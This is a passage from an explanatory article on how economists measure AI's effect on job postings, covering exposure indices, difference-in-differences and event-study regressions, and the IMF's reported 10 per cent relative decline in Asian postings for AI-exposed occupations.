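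Actual use can also respond to hiring. Firms that cannot find enough programmers may turn to AI, which would raise use where postings are already high, and firms that have frozen recruitment may do the same, which would raise use where postings are already low. A correlation between use and postings would therefore not show which caused the other. An exposure score from before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem because employers' later decisions could not have influenced it, so it makes sense to form the groups with that score and then use adoption data to check whether postings fell more in places where people took up AI. In the postings for the Asian chapter, according to Lee, only about 6 per cent of firms asked for AI skills. That is a minimum for the share using AI, since a firm can use it without mentioning it in an advertisement.

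### When an occupation changes group

Different indices rank many occupations similarly, with clerks near the top of most and roofers near the bottom. They differ mostly on professional jobs that combine office work with dealing with people. A schoolteacher needs strong language abilities, which raises the AIOE score, but a task index also scores supervising 30 children, which a chatbot can't do. The teacher's complementarity is probably high too. Teachers could easily be in the exposed group under plain AIOE and in the comparison group under another index.

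Moving one large occupation between the exposed and comparison groups can change the result considerably. Suppose each group has 1,000 postings, and 200 of those in the exposed group are for teachers. Postings for teachers then grow by 15 per cent because governments are building schools, the other exposed postings fall by 10 per cent, and the comparison group stays level. The exposed group drops to 720 + 230 = 950, a relative decline of 5 per cent. If a different index puts teachers in the comparison group, the exposed group falls by 10 per cent and the comparison group grows by 2.5 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,230. The same postings now show a relative decline of about 12 per cent (0.90 / 1.025 ≈ 0.88), more than double the first figure.

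The obvious precaution is to repeat the analysis with several indices. AlAzzawi and Hlasny (2026) did this when they used national labour-market surveys to classify jobs in Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia by exposure and complementarity. For a study of postings, it would also help to list the occupations that change group between indices and show how their postings moved. If the decline were between 8 and 12 per cent under every index, the choice of index would hardly matter. If it appeared under only one, the first step would be to check whether a few big occupations, such as teachers or nurses, were responsible.

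### Scores that predate the latest models

Felten and his co-authors published their index more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Most of the people they surveyed about "language modelling" had probably never used a language model. Pizzinelli and colleagues added complementarity but kept the older exposure scores. It is reasonable to doubt whether such an index can identify the occupations that AI affects in 2026.

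A comparison between groups depends on the order of the occupations, not the level of their scores. If better models have doubled every occupation's exposure, the same occupations are still above the median. Felten, Raj and Seamans later made a version that gave more weight to language modelling, and its ranking was close to the original. This suggests that the original ranking still works for chatbots. It may be less reliable for AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps on a computer, because a job's exposure to them also depends on how much of the whole job can be done on a screen.

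The tasks in a job also change while its exposure score stays fixed. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* used two rounds of an international survey of adult skills and found that exposure had risen in high-income countries, mainly because the tasks people do within their occupations had changed, rather than because workers had moved into more exposed occupations.

An outdated score is most likely to make the measured effect too small. Suppose AI reduces postings by 15 per cent in the exposed group and by 5 per cent in the comparison group, where it has spread to work nobody expected in 2021. The relative decline is then about 11 per cent (0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.89), which understates the fall in the exposed group and leaves out the fall in the comparison group. According to Lee, the IMF's projections for Asia assume that AI has no effect on less exposed occupations, and the chapter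 calls this assumption conservative.

The same problem could make an effect seem to level off. Lee reports that the gap in Asia appeared when AI could handle tasks that take a person about an hour, and did not widen as AI progressed to tasks that take a day. Employers may have stopped cutting back. But the gap would also stop widening if AI had begun to reduce demand in the comparison group as fast as in the exposed one. Economists could distinguish the two by checking whether postings in the comparison group had weakened in the occupations that newer indices rate as exposed.

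Another solution is a measure that changes over time. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* scores firms by their "agentic beta", which reflects their exposure to an index of how many tokens AI agents use (tokens are the small chunks of text that language models process). Unlike a fixed list of occupations, this measure can follow the spread of agents. But it only works for companies with the necessary financial data, which a small employer in Laos or Nepal won't have.

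### One score for every country

O*NET describes American jobs. When researchers apply its scores to 19 or 110 economies, they assume that an accountant in Dhaka does roughly the same work as one in Denver. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* tested this assumption by combining the AIOE with surveys that asked workers about their tasks. It found that workers in low-income countries are less exposed than those in high-income countries by about 0.8 US standard deviations. Most of the gap came from differences in the tasks people do within the same occupation, and it was closely linked to computer use and education.

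A 2026 working paper from the ILO and the World Bank, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, reaches a similar conclusion. They used skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the main targets of generative AI, even in occupations rated highly exposed. They argue that exposure measures should be adapted to a country's distance from the technological frontier. The paper covers 135 countries with around two-thirds of the world's employment, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

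Workers also need an internet connection to use most AI tools. People Matters reports that 441.8 million jobs in the countries studied could benefit from AI assistance, but that workers in 66.9 million of them, about 15 per cent, have no internet access. Workers in jobs that AI might automate are often already online, even in poor countries. According to eTrade for all, developing economies may therefore experience disruption before productivity gains. Demand for clerks could fall early even where average exposure is low.

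This is less of a problem for the IMF's comparison, which is between occupations in the same country. If every occupation in Bangladesh is less exposed than its American counterpart by the same amount, the order of occupations stays the same. But the order can change if the difference varies between occupations. Programming may be much the same everywhere, while office clerks use accounting software in one country and paper ledgers in another. A common score would put both kinds of clerk in the exposed group, and steady postings for clerks who use ledgers would pull the measured decline towards zero.

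The limited coverage of online postings may help here. An employer who advertises for a clerk on a job board is more likely to have computers in the office than one who hires by word of mouth. Clerks hired through online postings are probably more like American clerks than the country's clerks as a whole are, so the common score suits them better. But the result then applies only to this more digital part of the workforce.

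A direct test would estimate the decline separately for rich, middle-income and poor countries, or replace the common scores with country-specific ones. If local scores produced a larger decline in poorer countries, the common scores had understated it. If the decline remained near zero, slow adoption would be a likelier explanation, which data on actual use could help to check. The ILO (2026) did something similar for Southeast Asia in a July brief. It examined exposure and adoption together to judge where labour market changes were most likely, then looked at employment in the highly exposed occupations.

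## Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations over time

A fall in postings for exposed occupations is weak evidence about AI on its own, because a recession also reduces postings. Economists can account for this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in postings for less exposed occupations from the change for exposed ones. The method treats the change in less exposed occupations as what would have happened to exposed ones without AI.

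The simplest version needs only four numbers:

| | Postings before | Postings after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

Postings for less exposed occupations fell by 10 per cent. If postings for exposed occupations had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been 900 at the end. There were 810, a relative decline of 10 per cent (0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90).

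Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a slightly different answer, 19 − 10 = 9 percentage points. The two measures are close when the changes are small but can differ a lot when they are large. If the declines had been 60 and 50 per cent, the gap would be 10 percentage points, but the relative decline would be 20 per cent (0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80).

The same arithmetic applies when both groups grow. If exposed postings had risen from 1,000 to 1,080 and the others from 1,000 to 1,200, the relative decline would again be 10 per cent (1.08 / 1.20 = 0.90). The IMF may have made it easy for news reports to leave out the comparison group. According to 林, a slide in Kirti's Bangkok talk showed a fall of about 10 per cent in jobs where AI is more useful and did not mention other jobs. However, a reporter at the event recorded him making the comparison.

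### Putting the comparison into logs

Economists usually run this comparison on the natural logarithm of postings, because logs turn ratios into subtraction. For the table above:

(ln 810 − ln 1,000) − (ln 900 − ln 1,000) ≈ −0.211 + 0.105 ≈ −0.105

Raising e to the power of a log coefficient and subtracting 1 converts it to a proportional change. Here e^(−0.105) − 1 ≈ −0.10, a fall of 10 per cent. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, report the relative fall in US postings both ways, as 9 log points (hundredths of a log unit) and as about 8.6 per cent. The two figures are close for small changes, but a coefficient of −0.50 means a fall of 39 per cent, not 50.

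A regression can produce the same result from the four numbers:

ln(postings) = a + b × Exposed + c × After + d × (Exposed × After)

"Exposed" is 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the other, and "After" is 1 for the later period and 0 for the earlier one. The constant a is ln 1,000, or about 6.908. The coefficient b is zero because both groups start with 1,000 postings. The change in the comparison group is c, which is −0.105, and d is the extra change in the exposed group, also −0.105. (The last two match only because of the numbers in the table.)

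In the example where both groups grow, d is still −0.105, but c is +0.182. A study's headline figure normally comes from d, so readers also need c to tell whether postings in the comparison group rose or fell.

### The full regression

With many countries, industries and months, economists can estimate the gap between the groups separately for each period before and after the event. This is an event study. The global study's equation, base period, controls and standard errors are unconfirmed. The equation below is a standard one that fits what Lee describes for Asia, though the IMF's own may differ:

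ln(P_ocit) = β_t × Exposed_o + λ_t × Remote_o + α_oci + γ_cit + ε_ocit

- P_ocit is the number of postings for occupation o in country c, industry i and month t.
- Exposed_o is 1 if the occupation is in the exposed group and 0 if it isn't. It could also be the exposure score itself.
- β_t is the result of interest, with a separate value for each month. It is the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, compared with the gap in a base month such as October 2022, for which β is set at zero.
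- Remote_o measures whether people can do the occupation's work from home, and λ_t lets its effect on postings differ from month to month.
- α_oci is a fixed effect for each combination of occupation, country and industry.
- γ_cit is a fixed effect for each combination of country, industry and month.
- ε_ocit is whatever the other terms don't explain.

A β of −0.105 for March 2025 would mean that postings for exposed occupations, relative to those for less exposed occupations, were 10 per cent lower that month than in October 2022.

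Economists get a single number for the whole period by replacing the monthly values with one coefficient that applies to every month after the event. This is easier to report but hides how the effect changes over time. Liu and colleagues compared US occupations with above-median and below-median scores for AI substitution and found an average relative fall of 12 per cent. The fall was 6 per cent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18 per cent by the third, so the average understates the most recent figure.

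Economists also have to choose how to weight occupations. If every occupation counts equally, one with 30 postings a month affects the result as much as one with 30,000. Liberty Street Economics weighted occupations by their number of vacancies in 2019. Using a year before the event is sensible because weights from 2025 would give less influence to the occupations that had shrunk.

### What the fixed effects remove

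The first fixed effect, α, removes permanent differences, such as the larger number of advertisements for programmers than for actuaries. It also removes any gap in online coverage that stays constant.

The second, γ, removes anything that changes postings for all occupations in a given country, industry and month by the same proportion. Suppose a banking crisis cuts all bank postings by a further 20 per cent, so that the 810 and 900 in the first table become 648 and 720. The ratio between the groups is still 0.90, so the estimate doesn't change.

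The fixed effects don't remove changes that affected exposed occupations differently from others in the same country, industry and month. AI could cause such a change, but so could high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom if, for example, they reduced banks' hiring of programmers more than their hiring of branch staff. The fixed effects can't separate these causes from AI, however many countries the data include.

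The term for remote work addresses one rival explanation by letting jobs that people can do from home follow their own trend. The regression then compares exposed and less exposed occupations that are about equally suited to remote work. Few such pairs exist, since most office jobs score high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, so the estimate depends on a small number of unusual occupations and becomes less precise.

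Fixed effects can also remove part of the effect that economists want to measure. Take a country with two industries, in which postings in finance fall by 10 per cent for every occupation and postings in construction stay level:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, exposed | 800 | 720 |
| Finance, less exposed | 200 | 180 |
| Construction, exposed | 200 | 200 |
| Construction, less exposed | 800 | 800 |

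Without industry fixed effects, exposed postings fall from 1,000 to 920 and the others from 1,000 to 980, a relative decline of about 6 per cent (0.92 / 0.98 ≈ 0.94). With industry fixed effects, the relative decline is zero, because both groups fell at the same rate within each industry. Zero is the right answer if interest rates caused the fall in finance, but if banks had used AI to manage with fewer staff of every kind, the fixed effects would have removed a real effect of AI from the estimate.

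Economists can look for such an effect by comparing whole industries or firms. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, combined Lightcast postings with a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. They found no evidence that total postings had fallen in industries or firms with higher AI adoption. This makes it less likely that industry fixed effects would hide a large AI-driven fall in the United States. The result isn't conclusive, because growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, and their growth would offset any cuts. Liu and Webber also point out that they studied totals, so postings for particular occupations could still have fallen.

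Brynjolfsson and colleagues narrowed the comparison further by controlling for shocks to individual firms. They estimated a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The fall therefore can't be due simply to young programmers working at firms that were shrinking for other reasons. Firm shocks are harder to control for with job postings, because many don't name the employer.

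At the other extreme, Liberty Street Economics controlled only for lasting differences between occupations and for changes in the whole US economy. A slump limited to the technology industry could therefore appear in its estimates as a relative decline for exposed occupations.

### Why November 2022 is the event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became the first AI system of its kind that large numbers of office workers used. Liu and colleagues treat the release as an exogenous shock, meaning a change that the outcome under study did not cause. This is reasonable because OpenAI didn't time the release according to demand for particular occupations. Few employers could have adjusted their recruitment in advance, because hardly anyone outside the industry expected the release.

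A single date is also convenient for a study of 110 economies. If each country had its own starting date, economists would have to decide when AI arrived in Kenya or Peru, and employers' decisions might have influenced that date. But anything else that began to affect office jobs worldwide in late 2022 would coincide with AI's arrival in every country, so the 110 countries don't provide 110 independent tests.

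The date is also less clear-cut than it looks in the equation. Programmers could subscribe to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, companies opened their own chatbots to the general public in 2023. The technology also kept changing. ChatGPT could draft an email in 2022, while AI agents in 2026 can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. An event study can pick up a delayed effect because it estimates each period separately, but a longer delay weakens the link to the release. According to Lee, the gap in Asia opened in 2024 and 2025, and anything else that began to affect exposed occupations then would fit the timing equally well.

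The regression measures each gap against the base period, so the choice of base affects every estimate. Suppose that in October 2022 postings for exposed occupations were 5 per cent above their normal level relative to other occupations. A return to normal would appear as a relative decline of about 5 per cent (1 / 1.05 ≈ 0.95). Using the average of a year or two as the base makes the result less sensitive to one odd month, but doesn't help if the whole period was unusual.

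### Testing for parallel trends

Difference-in-differences relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two groups would have moved together if the event hadn't happened. Nobody can observe the years after 2022 without ChatGPT, so economists can only test this assumption indirectly, by checking whether the groups moved together before the release. If they did, it is more believable that they would have continued to.

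In an event study, this means checking that the values of β before the base period are all close to zero. The table below shows two invented cases, both with a gap of −0.10 by late 2024.

| Third quarter of | β if the groups moved together before | β if a gap was already opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2021 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 2022 (base) | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 2024 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

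In the first case, the gap stays near zero until the release and widens afterwards, as it would if AI were responsible. In the second, exposed occupations lose about 5 log points a year both before and after the release, so whatever caused the decline before 2022 could explain all of it.

A simple comparison of averages before and after would give a larger estimate for the second case, even though it shows no sign of an AI effect. In the first case, the average gap goes from 0 to −0.065, a relative decline of about 6 per cent. In the second, it goes from +0.05 to −0.075, a decline of about 12 per cent.

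Liberty Street Economics found something like the second case in US postings. It counted occupations as highly exposed if they scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then estimated the gap between these and other occupations for each quarter from 2018 to 2025, using the third quarter of 2022 as the base. If AI had reduced demand, the gap should have been indistinguishable from zero before the release, and a lasting gap should have appeared at some point afterwards. Exposed occupations declined relative to others, but the decline began before 2022, with no clear further break after the release, and the gap stabilised after 2023. The results were similar with other cut-offs. This doesn't prove that AI had no effect, since the earlier cause might have faded just as AI began to reduce demand, but that would be quite a coincidence, and the postings provide no particular reason to believe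 it.

A study can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another. Cerina and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's release reduced the total number of US postings in exposed occupations. They also found that postings for junior staff in these occupations fell considerably more than those for senior staff after the release, but this gap opened in 2021 and 2022 and did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Controlling for how suitable each job was for remote work before the release accounted for the difference. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look as if ChatGPT had caused the gap and AI was replacing beginners first.

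Economists can also run a placebo test, which means pretending that the event happened earlier. In the second invented case, pretending that ChatGPT was released in late 2020, two years early, gives an "effect" of about −7 per cent by 2022 (from +0.10 to an average of +0.025), which ChatGPT could not have caused. Some economists instead estimate the earlier trend and subtract it. In the second case, this would correctly leave no effect, but it assumes that the trend would have continued, which is doubtful if it came from a temporary hiring boom.

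Parallel trends can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose postings in exposed occupations grow from 1,000 to 1,100 before the release, while those in less exposed occupations grow from 500 to 600. Both groups gain 100 postings, so their trends are parallel in absolute numbers but not in logs, because the first group grows by 10 per cent and the second by 20. Percentages usually make more sense for groups of very different sizes, but the unit is still a choice, and a study should show that the trends are parallel in the unit it uses.

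A study can also pass because its estimates are too imprecise to reveal a problem. The number of postings is misleading here. Exposure differs between occupations and not between two advertisements for the same occupation, so if every country uses the same scores, the number of occupations limits how much can be learned. Suppose there are 218 exposed and 218 less exposed occupations, and that changes in log postings vary between occupations with a standard deviation of 0.30 for reasons unrelated to AI. The standard error, a measure of the typical random error in the estimated gap, is

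0.30 × √(1/218 + 1/218) ≈ 0.029

An estimate of −0.105 would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.16 to −0.05, or a relative decline of between 5 and 15 per cent. The same margin applies to the estimates before the release. In the second invented case, the gap of +0.05 in 2021 would be indistinguishable from zero, and the trend would be visible only in the data from 2020.

If economists treated all 700 million postings as independent, the standard error would shrink to about 0.00015 and nearly any difference would look significant. They usually cluster standard errors by occupation to account for postings in the same occupation rising and falling together. Adding countries improves precision if occupations follow different paths in each one, but much less if programmers' postings fall everywhere at once.

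According to Lee, the Asian analysis passes the test that the US analysis failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how wide the confidence intervals are and how many years of data precede the release, but he gives neither.

### When postings move between the groups

The method also assumes that the event leaves the comparison group alone. Suppose AI lets a bank's staff prepare reports faster, and the bank uses the savings to hire people who visit clients. It posts 50 fewer advertisements for analysts, an exposed occupation, and 50 more for client managers, which is less exposed:

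| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 950 |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The relative decline is about 9.5 per cent (0.95 / 1.05 ≈ 0.905), although exposed postings have fallen by only 5 per cent and total postings haven't changed. The method counts the 50 postings twice, once as a loss to the exposed group and once as a gain to the other. Economists call this a spillover between groups.

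The regression would give the same 9.5 per cent if exposed postings fell from 1,000 to 905 and the others stayed at 1,000, a net loss of 95 postings. The two situations are very different for someone looking for work, and readers need the raw totals for each group to tell them apart.

There is some evidence that US hiring has shifted between types of job. *Measuring the AI Hiring Shift*, a page from LinkUp, which sells job postings data, reports that the number of live US listings has stayed between 7 and 8 million since early 2022 while the mix of jobs has changed. It cites a 2026 study by Khosravi and Liu, based on 77.8 million LinkUp postings from 186 countries, which found that firms had changed what they hire for more than how much they hire. This fits the example of the bank, but listings could have fallen by as much as 12.5 per cent, from 8 to 7 million, and still be within the reported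 range.

Spillovers can also make the relative decline too small. If programmers who can't find work apply for less exposed jobs, employers may fill those jobs faster and stop renewing their advertisements. Postings in the comparison group could then fall too, depending on how the supplier counts renewals. This seems unlikely to matter much in Asia so far, because Lee reports that the IMF economists didn't see workers moving to less exposed occupations.

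Economists can check for spillovers by splitting the comparison group. Spillovers are most likely to change postings for less exposed jobs that employ similar people or belong to the same firms as exposed ones, such as client managers in banks. They are less likely to affect roofers and cooks. If postings for exposed occupations fell by 10 per cent relative to client managers but only 5 per cent relative to roofers, movement between related jobs would be a likely reason. However, roofers are also a worse guide to what would have happened without AI to exposed occupations such as analysts.

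### Effects on every occupation

Difference-in-differences can't detect an effect of AI that changes postings for all occupations by the same proportion. If AI led employers to cut every kind of posting by 10 per cent, postings in both groups would fall from 1,000 to 900, the ratio would be 1, and β would be zero. The fixed effects for country, industry and month would absorb the whole fall, just as they would absorb a recession. They would also absorb a rise, for instance if AI made firms more productive and those firms posted more jobs in every occupation.

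A relative decline can therefore be converted into a number of postings lost to AI only if AI had no effect on the comparison group. Suppose a country has 4 million postings for exposed occupations and a study finds a relative decline of 10 per cent. If the comparison group was unaffected, AI removed about 440,000 postings, since 4 million is 10 per cent below 4.44 million. If postings moved from exposed to less exposed occupations, the net loss could be zero. If AI reduced postings in both groups, but more in exposed occupations, the loss would be larger than 440,000.

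Detecting a common effect requires a comparison with a group that AI has affected less. Comparing firms, as Liu and Webber did, can reveal an effect on all the jobs in a firm that adopts AI, but it misses anything that adopters and non-adopters share, such as a change in the whole economy. Economists could also compare countries where many people use AI with countries where few do, and a pool of 110 economies would make this possible. But countries with high AI use also tend to be richer and to have different interest rates, industries and job boards, so the comparison would be much less convincing than one between occupations in the same industry.

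### Counts of zero

A regression in logs has to drop the many detailed categories with no postings, which can hide the effect completely. Suppose an exposed occupation has two postings in each of ten small countries. Employers in five of the countries then stop advertising for it, and nothing changes in the other five. Total postings fall by half, from 20 to 10, but a regression in logs shows no change because it uses only the five countries that still have postings.

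A common workaround is to add 1 to every count before taking the logarithm, so that a count of zero becomes ln 1, which is zero. The estimated percentage change then depends on the size of the counts. A fall from one posting to none becomes ln 1 − ln 2 ≈ −0.69, or a fall of 50 per cent. If the supplier hadn't removed duplicates and the same vacancy had produced three postings, the fall from three to none would become ln 1 − ln 4 ≈ −1.39, or 75 per cent. The employer did the same thing in both cases, and the true fall was 100 per cent.

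Poisson regression avoids this by modelling the expected count instead of its logarithm:

expected P_ocit = exp(β_t × Exposed_o + λ_t × Remote_o + α_oci + γ_cit)

The terms mean the same as before, and a β of −0.105 is still a relative decline of 10 per cent. But a count of zero is now an ordinary outcome, because a combination with an expected count of 0.4 will often have no postings in a given month. The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution exactly, as long as the equation describes their average correctly and the standard errors allow for extra variation. Only combinations that never have postings drop out, and these contain no information about change.

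The two methods can give different answers even when the data contain no zeros, because they average differently. Suppose postings for one occupation fall from 1,000 to 900 and those for another fall from 10 to 5. An unweighted regression in logs gives the two changes equal weight and estimates a fall of about 33 per cent. Poisson regression follows the totals, which drop from 1,010 to 905, and estimates a fall of about 10 per cent. Most people asking how many jobs employers advertise would want something closer to the second answer. When data are pooled across countries, however, following the totals also gives more influence to countries with very large job boards.

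## What the IMF found

Searches found no results from the global study, including any estimate of how far postings for exposed occupations fell worldwide, when a gap opened, whether it widened, or how it varied with country income, occupation or experience.

The Asian result is not a substitute for the global one. Even if the global pool includes all 40 million Asian postings, they make up less than 6 per cent of the 700 million total. If countries are weighted by their number of postings, a 10 per cent relative decline in Asia would add only about 0.6 of a percentage point to the worldwide figure.

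At the Bangkok meetings, Georgieva said that about 10 per cent of jobs might be transformed or newly created, that repetitive work will disappear, and that people who profit from the investment boom will generate service jobs. This 10 per cent is not a fall in postings, though readers could also mistake it for the missing result. Kurtenbach (2026) reports her remarks in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, an Associated Press story that mentions an IMF study without naming it. The study is probably the January note by Jaumotte and colleagues, who found new skills in about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies and linked them to higher spending on services.

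### The Asian result

The Asian chapter is titled "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era". Its main figures are below, as given in news reports and by IMF officials.

| Finding | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Postings for more exposed occupations down by nearly 10% | Less exposed occupations in the same country, industry and month | Lee; 林 and Georgieva in less detail |
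| No further fall after 2024 and 2025 | The same | Lee |
| About 6% of firms ask for AI skills | All firms in the postings | Lee |
| Faster growth in hiring at those firms | Firms that don't ask for AI skills | Lee |
| About 5% of workers change occupation in a year | All workers | Lee |

The 10 per cent figure has the best support, because Kirti and Georgieva both gave it publicly. Liu quotes Kirti as saying that employers still want people in these jobs "even as AI has gotten much better". That is consistent with the decline having stopped, but Kirti gave no number or date. The 6 and 5 per cent figures are less certain because they come only from Lee's article.

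The relative decline can stop growing without reversing. If postings for both groups of occupations now grow by 5 per cent, the relative decline stays at 10 per cent. Someone looking for a programming job would see more advertisements than a year earlier, but fewer than if postings for the two groups had grown at the same rate since 2022.

The decline probably varies widely between countries. For example, ten economies with a decline of 15 per cent and nine with a decline of 4 per cent would average about 10 per cent. According to Lee, the effect so far looks smaller in Asia's low-income economies, either because AI has spread less there or because online postings miss more of the job market. The coverage gives no figures by country, occupation or level of experience, and no margin of error. The margin matters especially for the plateau, because if each estimate could be off by three percentage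 points, the gap could have widened from 8 to 12 per cent and still look flat.

The IMF economists are most worried about countries with young populations that need many new jobs. Developing Asia needs 150 million over ten years, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Factories have become more capital-intensive and hire fewer people, so the new jobs would have to come from office-based services, where jobs are most exposed to AI. In India, Indonesia and the Philippines, Lee writes, future jobs are more exposed than existing ones. Graduate unemployment is already close to 30 per cent in some of the region's emerging economies, and about 70 per cent of Filipino graduates do work that doesn't require a degree. Ageing countries could benefit if they manage the short-term disruption, since AI might make up for their shrinking workforces.

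All of this depends on which industries grow over the next decade, so it doesn't follow from the 10 per cent decline. The effect in some of the poorer economies is also still small. But if employers there eventually respond to AI as those in richer economies have, the loss would be in jobs that governments are counting on.

### Setting the decline against AI's abilities

To judge whether better AI means fewer postings, the IMF economists compared the decline with a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

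The postings gap appeared around the time the horizon reached an hour and stayed the same as the horizon grew to a day. The IMF economists concluded that AI is changing work more than removing it.

If every doubling of the horizon had reduced postings by the same proportion, the decline would have reached about 18 per cent by the time the horizon was an eight-hour day. This rough calculation is based on the whole 10 per cent decline having occurred while the horizon grew from five minutes to an hour, which is about 3.6 doublings. Going from an hour to eight hours takes another three. A gap that stayed near 10 per cent is clearly different from 18 per cent, even with a margin of error of a few points.

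However, there is no strong reason to expect the same reduction from every doubling. An employer who needs reliable accounts can't use a model that fails half the time, no matter how long the tasks it attempts. Also, many exposed workers are clerks, and METR measured the horizon on software tasks, so it may be a poor guide to what AI can do with invoices and customer complaints.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. The best models could not do hour-long tasks until early 2025, so if the gap began to open in 2024, it began somewhat before the ability that is supposed to explain it. Models seem to have become able to do tasks that take a full working day only around the start of 2026, and the postings end in April. That leaves employers only a few months to try the new models, reorganise work and revise their hiring plans. The data can show that postings did not fall immediately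 when AI improved, but it is too early to conclude that the ability to do day-long tasks has no effect on them.

### Changed jobs and missing jobs

The IMF economists also have direct evidence that jobs are changing. Postings for exposed occupations increasingly list skills such as writing prompts, building AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up a company's documents before answering. According to 林, Kirti sorted the skills employers want into three kinds during the question session after his talk: everyday use of AI, specialised work with prompts and agents, and the ability to combine AI with a company's own data and knowledge. His slides showed that demand for skills had changed more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release.

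This supports the claim that AI is changing work, but the reported numbers suggest that it removes more work than it changes. In an occupation that would have had 1,000 postings without AI, a 10 per cent decline removes 100. If 6 per cent of the remaining 900 ask for AI skills, 54 have visibly changed, about half as many as have disappeared.

The comparison is crude because the 6 per cent is a share of firms, not postings, and is a minimum. But Lee reports that the IMF economists themselves thought the fall in hiring had so far outweighed the new opportunities. Their conclusion makes more sense as a description of the recent trend, in which requirements keep changing and the number of postings has stopped falling, than of the whole period since 2022.

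### Slow adoption or a recovery

The plateau could also mean that AI has not spread to many new firms. If accounting software reduces the number of bookkeepers a company hires each year from ten to eight, its postings fall once and then level off. Similarly, if a fifth of employers used AI to halve their postings for exposed occupations, total postings for those occupations would fall by 10 per cent and stay there until more employers adopted AI. Better models would not change hiring at firms that don't use them.

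There is a fair amount of evidence that AI adoption in Asia is uneven. In developing economies, AI use is concentrated among a few professionals, and Fan and Nguyen identified language as a barrier in those where English is not an official language. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) modelled the region's economies in an IMF working paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, and concluded that well-prepared advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and see growth gains immediately. Their model shows what could happen under their assumptions, not what firms have done. Still, the average would probably be flat if employers in rich economies had finished a first round of cuts and those elsewhere had hardly started.

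If the IMF is right that employers have decided they still need people, the gap should stay flat even where nearly every firm uses AI. If slow adoption explains the flat gap instead, it should widen as more firms start using AI, and should already be wider in countries and industries with high use. The smaller effect in low-income economies fits the slow-adoption explanation, but it could also result from the poor coverage of online postings there.

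A recovery in hiring may also have hidden a growing effect of AI. Lee points out that interest rates were high in 2024 and 2025 and the economy slowed, so AI may not have caused the whole decline. The invented figures below, in log points, show how two changing effects can produce a constant gap.

| | Effect of AI | Effect of the business cycle | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
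| April 2026 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

In this example the effect of AI more than doubles while the measured gap doesn't move.

Overall growth shows little sign of such a rebound. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reports that the IMF expects the Asia-Pacific economy to grow by 4.8 per cent in 2026, down from 5 per cent in 2025, though above the 4.4 per cent it forecast in April. And because of the fixed effects, a recovery could hide an effect of AI only if it helped exposed occupations more than others in the same industry.

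The AI boom itself may help explain the plateau. Georgieva describes the boom as a positive demand shock that has lifted growth, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware. A chip manufacturer with full order books needs more engineers and analysts, most of whom count as exposed to AI, and may need them even while AI tools let each one do more. If so, the plateau depends partly on continued investment.

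However, the decline is hard to explain by the business cycle alone. If high interest rates had caused most of it, the gap should have begun to close as conditions improved, but by April 2026 it reportedly had not. Slow adoption seems a more likely alternative to the IMF's reading. The plateau may also be specific to Asia or already out of date. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, describes a November report of a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including those that require several years' experience.

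### Firms that ask for AI skills

Firms that ask for AI skills have increased hiring faster than other firms, even within exposed occupations. The IMF economists see this as a further sign that AI and hiring can grow together. Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, gave much the same explanation as Kirti.

This finding makes the overall decline harder to explain. If hiring grew faster at firms that ask for AI skills, it must have been weaker than average at the others. Suppose the firms that ask for AI skills start with 10 per cent of the postings for exposed occupations and increase them by 10 per cent. For the total to fall by 10 per cent, postings at the other firms have to fall by about 12 per cent (0.10 × 1.10 + 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 0.90). The decline is therefore concentrated in firms that don't ask for AI skills in their advertisements. These firms may use AI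 without mentioning it, they may be losing business to competitors that use it, or they may have cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

The finding also doesn't show that adopting AI makes a firm hire more, because successful firms have money to spend on new technology and would probably have grown anyway. Firms that want AI skills are also more likely to be large, in technology or finance, and in big cities. Controlling for industry and country removes some of these differences but doesn't account for how well a firm is run.

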